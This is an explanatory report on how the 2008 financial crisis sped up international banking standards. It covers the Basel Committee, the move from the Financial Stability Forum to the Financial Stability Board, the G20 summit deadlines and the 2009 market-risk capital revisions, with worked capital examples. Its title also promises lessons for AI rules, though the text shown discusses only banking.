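# How the 2008 financial crisis sped up international banking standards, and what that implies for AI rules after a visible failure

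## The standard-setting bodies and how a banking standard is made

Supervisors from many countries agree on international banking standards, which are minimum rules for how banks must fund themselves and manage their risks. Before 2008 such agreements came slowly. The set known as Basel II appeared in June 2004 after almost six years of preparation. The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Ten months later the supervisors published stricter rules for banks' trading losses, and by the end of 2010 they had agreed on Basel III, a much larger overhaul. The episode is an obvious precedent for how quickly governments could agree on international rules for artificial intelligence after a serious and visible failure. How good a precedent it is depends partly on who writes a banking standard and how it comes to bind a bank.

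### From the first losses to Lehman

The crisis began in the US housing market, where prices peaked around mid-2006. As prices fell, more borrowers missed their repayments, especially "subprime" borrowers, who had low incomes or a record of missed payments. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Global Financial Crisis* explains that lenders had sold many of these loans in packages called mortgage-backed securities, which rating agencies treated as very safe. On 9 August 2007 the losses reached the markets in which banks lend to one another. The *79th Annual Report* of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks based in Basel, Switzerland, was published in June 2009 and traces what followed. In March 2008 JPMorgan Chase took over the failing investment bank Bear Stearns in a deal that the US authorities helped to arrange. By the end of August financial firms worldwide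 had written off about $500 billion. The US government took control of the mortgage financiers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on 7 September, and eight days later Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy after failing to find a rescuer.

Banks outside the United States had bought the same securities. In the report's first chapter, *Rescue, recovery, reform*, the BIS compared these securities to a virus that carried the disease abroad, because foreign buyers overpaid for bad assets and then suffered as badly as American ones. European banks were also vulnerable because they needed dollars. By mid-2007 they held more than $8 trillion of dollar assets, over $800 billion more than they owed in dollars. They covered the gap by swapping their own currencies for dollars, and they also borrowed heavily in short-term markets. American money market funds, where investors park cash and expect every dollar back,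 were among their largest lenders. By mid-2008 these funds had placed about $1 trillion with non-US banks.

On 16 September one such fund, Reserve Primary, announced that losses on Lehman's debt had cut the value of its one-dollar shares to 97 cents. By 19 September its investors had asked for $60 billion of its $62 billion. Investors in similar funds also withdrew their money, and foreign banks lost a main source of dollars when they most needed it. According to BIS records, on 29 September alone Britain nationalised the mortgage lender Bradford & Bingley, three European governments put capital into the banking group Fortis, and the German property lender Hypo Real Estate needed an emergency credit line.

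No country could have dealt with this through its own rules. A supervisor in Frankfurt had no say over mortgage lending in Florida. If a government had made only its own banks hold more capital, they would have lost business to foreign banks.

### Who sits on each body, and what it cannot do

In 1974 Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany and Franklin National Bank in the United States collapsed. According to the BIS's *History*, these failures prompted the central bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries to create the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the main body for bank rules. It has since grown to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions, all central banks or bank supervisors. Germany, for example, sends a member of the Bundesbank's executive board and the head of banking supervision at BaFin, its financial regulator, according to the Bundesbank's *Basel Committee on Banking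 Supervision* page. The delegates usually meet three times a year. They are senior enough to commit their institutions, but under the Basel Committee's *Charter* their decisions have no legal force, so they cannot compel banks or countries to act.

The Committee answers to the Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision (GHOS). Its members are roughly the delegates' bosses, meaning the governors of the member central banks and, where a separate agency supervises banks, the head of that agency. GHOS appoints the Committee's chair, sets the general direction of its work and endorses its major decisions. The governors' endorsement makes it awkward for their own staff to go back on a standard, but it does not make the standard law.

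The Financial Stability Forum (FSF) covered a wider field than banking and had even less power over it. The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, the seven large industrial democracies, founded it in 1999. The *Statement by FSF Chairman to IMFC, Washington* (1999) describes its purpose as exchanging information and cooperating in the supervision of financial markets. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators sat on it alongside the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the standard-setting committees. In April 2008 its national members came from the G7 countries plus Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore and Switzerland, so mainland China, India and Brazil had no seat.

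The Financial Stability Forum could diagnose problems and recommend action, but others had to carry out its recommendations. Its April 2008 report on the market turmoil named who would have to act on each one, such as central banks, national supervisors or the Basel Committee (Financial Stability Forum, 2008). The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which succeeded the Forum in April 2009, has more members and a broader mandate, but it also has no treaty basis, and it acknowledges on its *Work of the FSB* page that its policies are not legally binding.

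Securities regulators, who oversee stock and bond markets, have their own body, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). Its members cover more than 95% of the world's capital markets, in over 130 jurisdictions, according to figures that the financial-markets news service Mondo Visione carried in May 2026. Banks trade securities, so IOSCO's members worked with the Basel Committee on the capital rules for trading in the 1990s and again in 2005. IOSCO can recommend principles to regulators, but only the national regulator can license or fine a firm.

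The G20 consists of nineteen large economies, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. Its finance ministers and central bank governors have met regularly since 1999, and its heads of government first met in November 2008. The G20 has no founding treaty or permanent staff and cannot pass banking laws. But its presidents and prime ministers can tell the specialists what to finish and by when, and they have some influence over the ministries that must later implement the result.

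### Capital, risk weights and the two books

A bank lends mostly money that it has borrowed or taken in as deposits. Its capital is the value of what it owns minus what it owes (US Congressional Research Service, *Bank Capital Requirements*, 2026). Most of this is shareholders' money. When borrowers default, the loss comes out of capital first, and a bank that has run out of capital can no longer repay everyone it owes. A capital requirement sets the minimum capital a bank must have.

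Supervisors usually measure capital against risk-weighted assets, meaning each asset multiplied by a percentage for its riskiness. Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, the text now current, a bank's total capital must be at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, the same figure as in the Committee's first capital accord of 1988. At least 4.5% must be common equity, chiefly ordinary shares and retained profits, which absorb losses best. A small invented bank, with simplified weights, shows the sum:

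| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $100 million | 0% | $0 |
| Home mortgages | $100 million | 50% | $50 million |
| Business loans | $100 million | 100% | $100 million |
| Total | $300 million | | $150 million |

Eight per cent of $150 million is $12 million, so this bank can fund 96% of its assets with deposits and debt. Suppose it holds $12 million of capital and $6 million of its business loans go bad. Capital falls to $6 million, risk-weighted assets to $144 million, and the ratio to about 4.2%. To get back to 8%, the bank can raise roughly $5.5 million from investors, at a time when few people want bank shares. Or it can shed loans until its risk-weighted assets fall by nearly half, to $75 million. When many banks shed loans at once, even firms that never owned a mortgage security cannot borrow.

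Supervisors are wary of raising requirements during a slump because of the same arithmetic. The Financial Stability Forum gave this reason for delay in April 2008, months before Lehman failed, when it announced that higher charges would be introduced "over time to avoid exacerbating short-term stress".

Risk weights can also be wrong. The Congressional Research Service notes that before the crisis, banks favoured highly rated mortgage securities partly because they expected them to earn more than other assets with the same weight. The securities then lost far more than anyone had planned for. Supervisors therefore also use a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores the weights.

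How much capital an asset needs also depends on why the bank holds it. Loans and other assets that the bank plans to keep go in the banking book, where capital mainly covers the risk that borrowers will not repay. Positions that the bank expects to sell soon, or holds to profit from price movements, go in the trading book. The bank revalues these positions daily, and the capital covers a fall in their market price. From the end of 1997, a rule change let banks estimate the risk of such a fall with their own statistical models, known as value-at-risk models.

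The same bond can therefore carry two different capital requirements. In the banking book, a $10 million company bond with a 100% risk weight needs $800,000 of capital. In the trading book, the requirement may come from a model based on how much the prices of such bonds have moved recently, so it can be small after a few calm years. Under the older definition, which the Basel Committee's *Boundary between the banking book and the trading book* preserves, the choice of book depended on the bank's "trading intent", as documented in its own policies and trading strategy. That left banks some room to choose the book with the lower requirement. The current text adds lists of instruments presumed to belong in the trading book, and a bank needs its supervisor's explicit approval to depart from that presumption.

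### From first draft to application date

Technical experts from central banks and supervisory agencies draft a standard in working groups that any member institution may join. The Basel Committee then publishes the draft for comment, as its *Charter* requires for standards. Consultation normally lasts 90 days, or 45 for technical amendments, though the Committee may shorten or lengthen it in exceptional cases. Any time a standard takes beyond this consultation period is spent on argument and calculation.

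In a quantitative impact study, banks calculate what they would have to hold if the draft applied to their actual portfolios, and the Committee uses the results to set the final numbers. A study may run alongside the consultation or lead to a second draft. Without data from the banks, nobody can tell whether a formula that looks sensible would double the requirement for one business and halve it for another.

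The Committee settles the final text by consensus and seeks the endorsement of GHOS for major decisions. Because a majority cannot outvote a reluctant member, that member has some leverage, and a later start date is one of the easier concessions for the others to make. The published standard comes with a timetable for members to follow.

At this point the standard does not yet bind any bank. The Charter commits members to put standards into domestic rules through their ordinary procedures, which differ. In the United States, three federal agencies (the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) write capital rules under laws that leave the level of capital largely to their judgment, although Congress has occasionally stepped in. A bank under the Federal Reserve follows the resulting US regulation, which is published in the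 eCFR, the online edition of the federal code. In the European Union, this step requires legislation. Two EU regulations, from 2019 and 2024, introduced the Committee's new trading-book framework (European Banking Authority, 2026). A bank must comply only from the application date in the domestic rule.

Since 2012, the Basel Committee has tracked which members have adopted the Basel III standards, and teams of peers have checked whether domestic rules match them. The Committee's *Policy development and implementation review* page calls this work the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. A bad report can embarrass a government but carries no fine.

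The Basel Committee sets standards without treaties. A treaty creates obligations between states under international law, and in many countries parliament must approve it before the government can ratify it. The chapter *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance of Banking* describes the Committee's standards as informal law, noting that its Charter is not a treaty and that it has no legal personality. Supervisors can therefore reach an agreement and publish it without a parliamentary vote, but the agreement creates no duty for any bank until domestic authorities impose one.

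The standards have influence despite having no legal force. According to the Basel Committee's own history, virtually every country with internationally active banks eventually adopted the 1988 accord, whether or not it was a member of the Committee. One reason is that many of the people who agree a standard also run the agencies that must apply it. The Financial Stability Board says this of its own members, arguing that they have the authority to carry out what they agree. Officials have more of this authority in some places than in others. American agencies can write the capital rule themselves, but they must still propose it, and their leaders may have changed by then. In the EU, the decision passes to legislators who had no seat in Basel.

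A standard can thus take effect years after it is agreed, even when nothing goes wrong. The governors approved the 1988 accord that July, and banks had until the end of 1992 to meet it. The delay can be much longer when there is less goodwill. The Basel Committee completed the last major parts of Basel III in 2017, but the Congressional Research Service reported that the American rule to implement them was still a proposal in July 2026.

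## How the G20 summits set deadlines and created the Financial Stability Board

Officials had already been working for a year on much of the financial reform programme that G20 leaders announced in November 2008, two months after Lehman failed. In October 2007, after the first summer of losses, the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors asked the Financial Stability Forum to work out what had gone wrong and make recommendations by their Washington meeting the following April.

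### The programme that existed before Lehman

Mario Draghi, then governor of the Bank of Italy, chaired the Forum and led the working group that wrote the report. The group's members included the chairmen of the Basel Committee and of IOSCO's technical committee. Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, took part as chairman of the central banks' committee on payment systems. The group therefore addressed many of its recommendations to committees that its own members chaired.

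The Financial Stability Forum made 67 recommendations in its report of 7 April 2008 and set a date for each. The Basel Committee was to issue draft guidance by July on liquidity, meaning a bank's ability to find cash when payments fall due. IOSCO was to revise its code of conduct for credit rating agencies by the middle of the year. National supervisors had until the end of 2008 to set up a "college" for each of the largest financial institutions, where supervisors from the countries it operated in would share information. About a third of the recommendations had only "2008" and a dash as their date, meaning that work would start that year and continue.

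On 12 April, Draghi (2008) told the IMF's ministerial committee in *Statement by Mario Draghi* that the matter was urgent. He said the authorities had known or suspected some of the weaknesses before the turmoil began, and that reforms already in preparation might have reduced the damage if they had been in force. In some cases, he added, international rule-making had been "too slow given the pace of innovation in financial markets".

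The ministers had set a faster pace the day before. In the G7's *Statement of G-7 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2008), they endorsed the report and identified some recommendations to implement within 100 days, by 20 July, and others by the end of the year. They also asked the Forum for an update in June and a full report in the autumn. So the G7 was setting deadlines, naming responsible bodies and scheduling progress reports seven months before the first G20 summit.

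The early deadlines produced results. According to the Financial Stability Forum's *Update on the Implementation of the FSF's Recommendations* (2008), IOSCO released its revised code on 28 May. The International Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose rules companies in over 100 countries use, set up a panel on how to value securities that nobody is trading. On 10 October, 25 days after Lehman failed, the Forum reported that the responsible bodies had addressed all 100-day items on time.

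However, an item could count as "addressed" before the work was finished. The G7 had asked the accounting board only to begin urgent work on the separate companies through which banks had held mortgage securities outside their own accounts, so that item counted as done although a draft standard was not due until the end of the year. The liquidity guidance was a more solid achievement, since the Basel Committee published a draft in the summer and the final text in September.

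In July 2008, while Lehman was still in business, *The FSF's Agenda for Financial Reform* (Cornford, 2008) described the Forum's report as the "most complete multilateral statement of the reform agenda" from countries with major financial centres. For the parts of the programme that came from this report, measuring the speed of reform from Lehman's failure starts almost a year too late.

### From 67 recommendations to 47 actions

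The leaders of the G20 met in Washington on 15 November 2008, 61 days after Lehman failed. The G20's *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008) set out common principles and attached an Action Plan, which the G20 later numbered as 47 actions. Helleiner (2010), in *What Role for the New Financial Stability Board*, an early study by a political scientist, found that the details "followed very closely" those of the Forum's road map. A selection of the actions shows where that is true and where it is not:

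| Washington action, November 2008 | Earlier counterpart in the Forum's work |
|---|---|
| Strengthen capital requirements for structured credit and securitisation | April 2008: the Basel Committee to propose higher requirements that year |
| Set up colleges for all major cross-border institutions | April 2008: colleges for the largest institutions by the end of the year |
| Improve accounting for off-balance-sheet vehicles | April 2008: the accounting board to improve its standards in 2008–09 |
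| Make rating agencies label complex products differently | April 2008: agencies to use a different scale or added symbols |
| Reduce the tendency of rules to amplify booms and slumps | April 2008: supervisors to assess this in Basel II; wider study under way by October |
| Review which firms and markets escape regulation | October 2008: the Forum to reassess the scope of regulation |
| Register credit rating agencies | None |
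| Agree on a single definition of bank capital | None |
| Draw up unified best practices for hedge funds | None |
| Act against tax secrecy | None |
| Bring emerging economies into the Forum | None |
| Review the resources of the IMF and World Bank | None |

Roughly half of the 47 actions have a recognisable counterpart among the 67 recommendations. The share depends on how loosely one matches them, because some items on both lists are vague. The overlap is greatest in banking, where nearly all of the fifteen actions on prudential oversight and risk management continued something the Forum had already recommended.

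The leaders also took up work the Forum had begun between April and November. In October the Forum was studying four possible causes of exaggerated booms and slumps: capital rules, the money banks set aside for bad loans, pay, and the interaction between asset values and borrowing. In the Washington plan, the leaders asked for recommendations on the same four. The plan also included a review of the scope of regulation, "with a special emphasis on institutions, instruments, and markets that are currently unregulated", a phrase the Forum had used five weeks earlier.

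The supervisors had no authority over most of what the leaders added at the Washington summit. However early they had started, they could not have given the IMF more money or negotiated over tax secrecy. A few of the new items concerned banks, such as the common definition of capital, but the leaders set no deadline for that one.

### How the summit procedure worked

Of the Washington plan's 47 actions, 28 were "immediate actions" due by 31 March 2009, 136 days after the summit, and the other 19 were "medium-term actions" without a deadline. The leaders made their finance ministers responsible for the whole plan, with Brazil, Britain and South Korea coordinating, and promised to meet again by 30 April 2009 to review the results.

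The G20 assigned some actions to a specific body. The Basel Committee, for instance, was to study stress tests, in which a bank estimates its losses in a severe downturn. The G20 addressed other actions to "regulators" or "authorities" in general, which made it harder to identify a country that did nothing.

The leaders could not compel the Basel Committee or the accounting board to act, but the deadlines and the follow-up summit gave the people who worked there a reason to finish some of their work. A central bank governor knew that the finance minister would ask about progress before the end of March, and that the head of government would present a list of actions to the press in April. The London summit met on 2 April, two days after the 31 March deadline, and the G20 published an account of every action that day.

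The procedure was weak where tasks were loosely worded, because a body could meet its deadline and leave the hard decisions for later. Accounting standard-setters, for example, had to "significantly advance their work" on off-balance-sheet vehicles, which they could do without finishing it. The Basel Committee had to "study the need for" new stress-testing models.

Each deadline led to more colleges of supervisors, but even this concrete task slipped from one date to the next. The Forum wanted its colleges in place by the end of 2008, and the Washington summit set a similar task for the end of March 2009. By the London summit, both dates had passed and 28 colleges existed. The leaders gave supervisors until June to set up the rest.

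### What the bodies had finished by April 2009

The G20's *Progress Report on the Actions of the Washington Action Plan* (2009) has one column for progress and another for next steps. Twelve of the 28 urgent actions fall into three rough groups:

| Task due by 31 March 2009 | State on 2 April 2009 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the Forum | Forum had invited the remaining G20 countries | Finished |
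| Check whether rating agencies had adopted IOSCO's code | IOSCO had completed its review | Finished |
| Discourage pay that rewards short-term risk | Forum had published principles | Finished text |
| Strengthen cross-border crisis management | Forum had published principles | Finished text |
| Raise capital requirements for structured credit | Basel Committee had published proposals | Consultation |
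| Develop stress testing | Basel Committee had published draft guidance | Consultation |
| Improve off-balance-sheet accounting | Accounting board had published a draft, expected to take effect in 2011 | Consultation |
| Protect markets against manipulation | IOSCO had proposed four principles on short selling | Consultation |
| Improve disclosure of complex products | Supervisors were enforcing practices from the Forum's April 2008 report | Continued work |
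| Measure concentrations of risk | Supervisors were using existing rules; Basel Committee would review its guidelines later in 2009 | Continued work |
| Reassess firms' risk models | A group of senior supervisors was assessing large firms | Continued work |
| Set up supervisory colleges | 28 existed | Continued work |

Most of the tasks the bodies had finished were ones they could settle among themselves. The Forum could invite new members and publish principles on pay without asking a parliament or calculating the cost to each bank. The review of rating agencies was the only item for which the G20 recorded that it planned no further action.

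Capital requirements were harder to finish by the leaders' deadline of 31 March. The Basel Committee published its drafts on securitisation in January 2009, and a normal 90-day consultation that opens in January runs into April. The deadline therefore allowed enough time for a draft, but not for a final standard unless the Committee shortened the comment period.

The accounting board came closest to setting a hard rule. The Financial Stability Forum (2009) noted in an update that the board had finalised an amendment in March. It would require companies that use the board's rules to disclose more about how they value complex financial products and about their liquidity risk.

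Some of the reported progress predated the plan. Under risk management, the G20 listed the Basel Committee's liquidity principles, which the Committee had published two months before the Washington summit. Rating agencies had based their new codes on IOSCO's revision of May 2008. These entries belong in the progress report, which covers all action before the London summit, but they do not show that the Washington deadline made anyone work faster. The pay principles are better evidence of that, because the Forum had only begun to study bankers' pay in the autumn of 2008 and had a text ready for London.

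### London and Pittsburgh

In London, the leaders set deadlines for several tasks that the Washington summit had left open. The G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009) called for a system for registering and overseeing rating agencies, and guidelines for a common definition of capital, by the end of 2009. The Basel Committee and national authorities had until 2010 to agree on a global framework for liquidity. The leaders also asked for a leverage ratio to supplement the risk-weighted capital ratio, but promised not to raise the minimum capital standard until recovery was assured.

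Some demands grew stronger between the two meetings. In November the leaders wanted the hedge fund industry to propose unified best practices. In April they agreed that hedge funds or their managers would have to register with the authorities and disclose information such as their borrowing, with an exemption for small funds where appropriate. They gave the new Financial Stability Board until the end of the year to develop the measures.

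Bankers' pay shows how one meeting led to the next. In Washington the leaders left open whether firms would change their bonus schemes voluntarily or regulators would force them to. In London they endorsed the Forum's principles, which tie bonuses to risk and to how long losses take to appear. National supervisors had to ensure "significant progress" in that year's pay round, and they could raise a firm's capital requirement if its scheme was bad. On 5 September, in the G20's *Declaration on Further Steps to Strengthen the Financial System* (2009), the finance ministers told the Board to bring detailed proposals to the Pittsburgh summit later that month and to explore limits on total bonuses.

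The ministers could also report that regulators had agreed on tougher capital requirements for risky trading and that more than thirty supervisory colleges existed. In their Pittsburgh statement, the G20 leaders (2009) reviewed the work since April and wrote that they had "started to implement sweeping reforms". "Implement" overstated the progress on capital standards, which the Basel Committee had published only in July.

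At Pittsburgh, the G20 leaders also set deadlines for the Board's work on non-member countries. Helleiner recounts that they wanted a progress report in November 2009 on jurisdictions that did not cooperate with foreign regulators, and a review process to start by February 2010. The Board kept to the timetable by narrowing the task. It planned to begin with jurisdictions whose size and weak compliance posed a risk to financial stability, and to check only whether they cooperated and exchanged information with foreign regulators. In February it drew up a first list and began talking to the jurisdictions on it.

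The United States pushed hardest for these arrangements. Helleiner's explanation is that voters were demanding stricter rules for American banks, but officials feared business would move abroad if the country acted alone. Common standards would let them tighten the rules without that loss. Geithner, then US Treasury Secretary, said around the time of the Pittsburgh summit that countries which had agreed on higher standards would have a "huge interest" in holding one another to them.

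The follow-up summits soon became permanent. *The G-20 Toronto Summit Declaration* (2010) describes the June 2010 meeting as the first in the G20's "new capacity as the premier forum for our international economic cooperation". Officials could now expect another review after each summit, although the summits no longer took place during a banking panic.

### New seats at the table

Before 2009, countries such as China, India and Brazil had little say in the standards that rich countries wanted them to adopt. According to Helleiner, developing countries responded by insisting that the IMF and World Bank's reviews of national financial systems, known as the Financial Sector Assessment Program, remain voluntary and that governments be able to block publication of the results. By September 2008, 126 countries had completed or begun a review, but China, Argentina, Indonesia and the United States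 had not.

At the Washington summit, the G20 leaders declared that the Financial Stability Forum "must expand urgently" and told other standard-setters to review their membership. In March 2009 the Forum decided to invite the eleven G20 countries that were not yet members, along with Spain and the European Commission.

The Basel Committee enlarged its membership in two steps. At the start of 2009 its members came from thirteen countries: the G7, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. By the London summit it had added Australia, Brazil, China, India, Mexico, Russia and South Korea. By June it had invited the remaining G20 countries, which were Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Brazil, China and India also joined the committee that prepares IOSCO's standards. The committee on payment systems added nine countries in July.

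Members of the Financial Stability Board had to implement international standards and let other members review them, which the Forum had not required. Delegations varied in size. According to Helleiner, the G7 countries and Brazil, Russia, India and China received three representatives each. Australia, South Korea and four others had two, and seven members, including Indonesia and South Africa, had one.

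### How the Forum became the Board

In its founding statement, issued on the day of the London summit, the Financial Stability Board (2009) described itself as the expanded Forum, "re-established" with a broader mandate. It kept the Forum's three tasks: to assess weaknesses in the financial system, oversee action against them, and help national authorities share information. Its new tasks included running exercises with the IMF to give early warning of crises, writing guidelines for the colleges of supervisors, and advising on market developments and on how well countries were meeting existing standards.

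The Board's most important new task for rule-making was to conduct joint reviews of the standard-setters' work, checking that it was timely and left no gaps. The Basel Committee, IOSCO and the others would report to the Board, but "without prejudice to their existing reporting arrangements or their independence". The Board could therefore ask the Basel Committee why a standard was late, but it could not write the standard itself.

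The founders of the Financial Stability Board had not quite settled how much authority it should have. Under the Board's own statement, it would "manage" planning for a crisis at a large cross-border firm. The leaders' declaration of the same day used "support" instead, and according to Helleiner, so did the Board's eventual mandate.

The organisation became more elaborate. Central bank governors or their deputies, heads of the main regulators and deputy finance ministers would meet in a plenary twice a year. A steering committee would run the work between meetings, and three standing committees would cover weaknesses in the system, cooperation among supervisors, and the application of standards. The organisation would also have a full-time secretary general and a secretariat that Helleiner judged "slightly larger" than before.

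The duty to undergo peer review was a bigger departure. Officials from other member countries would examine how a member applied international standards, relying partly on IMF and World Bank assessments. The Board also planned reviews of how all its members handled a single subject, starting with pay. In January 2010 the members promised to undergo an IMF and World Bank assessment every five years and to publish the detailed results. This committed the United States and China, neither of which had undergone such an assessment when Lehman failed.

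It took longer to start these reviews than to set up the Board. The Financial Stability Board (2010) published its first review of a single country, Mexico, in September 2010, seventeen months after the London summit. It expected to complete the next two, of Italy and Spain, in early 2011.

Much stayed the same. Draghi remained chairman, the secretariat stayed at the BIS in Basel, and the plenary decided by consensus. Like the Forum, the Board could not compel its members, so a government that broke its promise to apply a standard risked a critical report from its peers. The Board was more willing to threaten non-member countries, warning that it might publicly name those that refused to cooperate.

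### Was it more than a new name?

This continuity leaves the leaders open to the criticism that they mostly changed a name. *G20 fires starting gun on global systemic risk regime*, in the trade publication Risk.net, reported that the Forum would be "given greater powers and renamed". At Pittsburgh, however, Geithner called the Board "a fourth pillar" of the system of international cooperation that governments had built after the Second World War. About a year after the Board's founding, *The Financial Stability Board*, a collection of short memos, repeated the claim as a question in its subtitle, "An Effective Fourth Pillar of Global Economic Governance?"

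Helleiner supplies much of the evidence for the sceptics, though he does not go as far as they do. He considers the creation of the Board the most important change in how countries govern financial standards, largely because it placed new obligations on members. But he doubts that it could do everything its founders wanted. It had to get countries to comply, build agreement on what the standards should contain, and win acceptance from countries that had no seat. If it could not do all this, he expected it to take a more modest role, helping regulators to cooperate while countries kept different rules.

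The Forum's history gave grounds for such doubts. It was energetic at first, after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. In 2000 it proposed penalties for offshore financial centres that ignored international standards, and it published a list ranking such centres by the quality of their supervision. But the IMF took over the assessments, and in 2005 the Forum declared its list "no longer operative". It published no more working-group studies on particular subjects until the crisis broke out in 2007. The Board had the same informal basis, so it too could fade without anyone deciding to abolish it, and its new powers would have little effect if governments lost interest again.

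The G20 leaders could create the Financial Stability Board quickly because they converted an existing body, the Financial Stability Forum. On 15 November 2008 they called for a larger Forum, and 138 days later they established the Board. It had an office, a chairman and a programme of work from its first day, and nobody had to negotiate a treaty or wait for parliaments to ratify one.

The IMF, by contrast, rests on a treaty, and its reforms show how slow that route can be. Its governors had approved an amendment to its founding agreement in 1997, and at the London summit the leaders were still calling for its "urgent ratification". They also had to promise to carry out a reform that the IMF's members had agreed to a year earlier, which would give emerging economies more votes.

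Both views can be right, because the informality that made the Board quick to create also left it weak. If its founders had insisted on binding powers in April 2009, they would probably have had no new body to announce in London, and perhaps none for years. The Board they created could immediately coordinate work and put pressure on its members, but its organisation remained unsettled. In April 2012, three years after its creation, the Board held a roundtable in Mexico City on its own future. Scott (2012), a Harvard law professor, said in a speech to that meeting, *A Medium Term (5-10 Year) Vision for the Financial Stability Board*, that the meeting's purpose was to put the Board "on an enduring organizational footing".

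## The 2009 market-risk revisions

The tougher trading rules that finance ministers reported in September 2009 were the first capital standard the Basel Committee completed after Lehman failed. The Committee published them on 13 July 2009, 301 days after the bankruptcy. They raised the capital banks must hold against their trading books and became the main part of the package known as Basel 2.5. Ten months is fast for a capital standard, but the Committee had agreed on the first element four years earlier and still had several details to settle when it published the final text.

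### What value-at-risk missed

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. The 1996 rules, which took effect at the end of 1997, used a probability of 1% and a period of ten trading days. Banks commonly estimate VaR by calculating what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each day of the past year. With 250 trading days, the third-largest loss marks roughly the worst 1%. Banks often convert this one-day figure to ten days by multiplying it by the square root of ten, about 3.16, so a one-day loss of $6.3 million gives a ten-day VaR of about $20 million. This shortcut assumes that each day's price movement is independent of the one before.

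A bank's capital requirement was its VaR from the previous day or a multiple of its average VaR over the past 60 business days, whichever was higher. The multiplier was at least three, and the bank's supervisor would raise it if actual losses exceeded the model's estimates too often. With an average VaR of $20 million and a multiplier of three, the bank in this example needed $60 million. According to GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital*, critics called the ten-day period overly conservative because a bank could sell many of its positions sooner in normal markets.

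The rule worked badly for traded credit, meaning company bonds, mortgage securities and similar products that banks held in the trading book. The Basel Committee's *Guidelines for computing capital for incremental risk in the trading book* (2009) listed the reasons. VaR did not account for how hard some positions were to sell. It could also miss very large losses that came less often than two or three times a year. In the example above, the worst day of the year could have cost $100 million instead of $10 million without changing the VaR. Scaling up from a single day did not capture the risk that prices would keep falling for weeks or months. Banks could also use as little as one year of data, so a calm year led to a low capital requirement, however risky the portfolio.

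During the crisis, banks lost far more on their trading books than the rules had required them to hold in capital. Most of the losses fell outside the 99%, ten-day value-at-risk estimate. They came as rating agencies downgraded the securities, investors demanded more interest for holding risky debt, which pushed its price down, and buyers disappeared, rather than from defaults.

The trading book had lighter capital requirements, as Reuters noted in *Banks face doubling of trading book capital* (2009). A bank could therefore hold little capital against a security that nobody would buy in a crisis, on the theory that the bank would soon sell it.

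### From a default charge to a full package

The supervisors had noticed part of this problem well before the crisis. In July 2005 the Basel Committee and IOSCO agreed that banks that modelled specific risk, the risk tied to individual issuers, must also hold capital against defaults that their VaR models did not capture. They did so because trading books held a growing amount of hard-to-sell credit.

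The agreement still needed a method for calculating the charge. The Committee published draft guidelines in October 2007 and collected data from banks late that year to estimate the cost. By then banks were already reporting losses that the charge would not cover. In March 2008, six months before Lehman failed, the Committee decided to widen the charge beyond defaults. Several global banks had also argued against singling out default risk, commenting that it did not fit how they managed risk and could be burdensome.

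The Committee consulted on the wider charge in July 2008 and published new drafts in January 2009. One of them, *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework*, added stressed VaR, a second VaR figure that banks would calculate from crisis-period prices. It also applied the banking book's capital charges to all securitised products in the trading book. At the same time, before the revisions were final, the Committee announced a longer-term "fundamental review" of trading capital that was intended to replace them. This became the trading-book review (FRTB).

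The Basel Committee received 30 letters on its January drafts from banks, industry associations, supervisors and others, and it thanked the industry for its comments in the final version, *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009). The working group that wrote the text had two American co-chairs, one from the Federal Reserve and one from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator. Of the countries that joined the Committee in 2009, only Brazil and South Africa had a representative in the group. The enlarged Committee approved the package at its meeting on 8–9 July and announced the approval four days later (Basel Committee, 2009).

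The parts of the final text were of very different ages:

| Part of the revisions | First agreed or proposed | Time until the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for defaults | July 2005 | 4 years |
| Charge for losses short of default | March 2008 | 16 months |
| Stressed VaR | January 2009 | 6 months |
| Exception for correlation trading | After the January 2009 draft | Under 6 months |

Supervisors took stressed VaR from public proposal to final standard in 178 days, which is the best evidence here of how fast they could work after Lehman. It was also the easiest part to design, because banks already had VaR models and could run them on older prices with some adjustments. The charge for defaults and downgrades required a new kind of model, and the Committee had been working on it since before the crisis.

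The Committee saved more time by not waiting for the results of its impact study. It issued its *Instructions for the trading book impact study* (2009) on 9 March, adopted the standard in July and published the results in October.

### The new charges

Stressed VaR uses the same 1% probability, ten-day period and current portfolio as ordinary VaR, but the bank must take the price history from a continuous 12-month period of severe stress. The Committee suggested that 2007–08 would suit many portfolios. A bank that trades mainly oil or Asian currencies may have had its worst year at another time, so each bank must also consider other periods and get its supervisor's approval for its choice. Because the stress period stays in the calculation, a run of calm months no longer brings down the whole requirement. Banks must calculate stressed VaR at least once a week.

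The incremental risk charge grew out of the 2005 agreement on defaults. It covers defaults and "migration", a change in a borrower's credit rating, for ordinary credit products such as company bonds. A bank can calculate it by simulating the coming year many times and adding up its losses from defaults and rating changes in each run. The charge is the loss that only one run in a thousand exceeds, a confidence level of 99.9% over one year. This standard is comparable to the one for banks that model the credit risk of their loans, so it narrows the gap between the two books.

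The model must also reflect how long the bank would need to sell or hedge each position. The minimum is three months for the incremental charge, compared with ten days for VaR. The Committee did not prescribe a particular model. It explained that the industry had no single standard for these problems, so banks would have considerable flexibility in applying its principles.

Even the wider incremental charge does not cover every cause of the 2007–08 losses. It leaves out the fall in prices when investors demand more interest on all risky debt while ratings stay the same. Banks have to capture that loss in VaR and stressed VaR.

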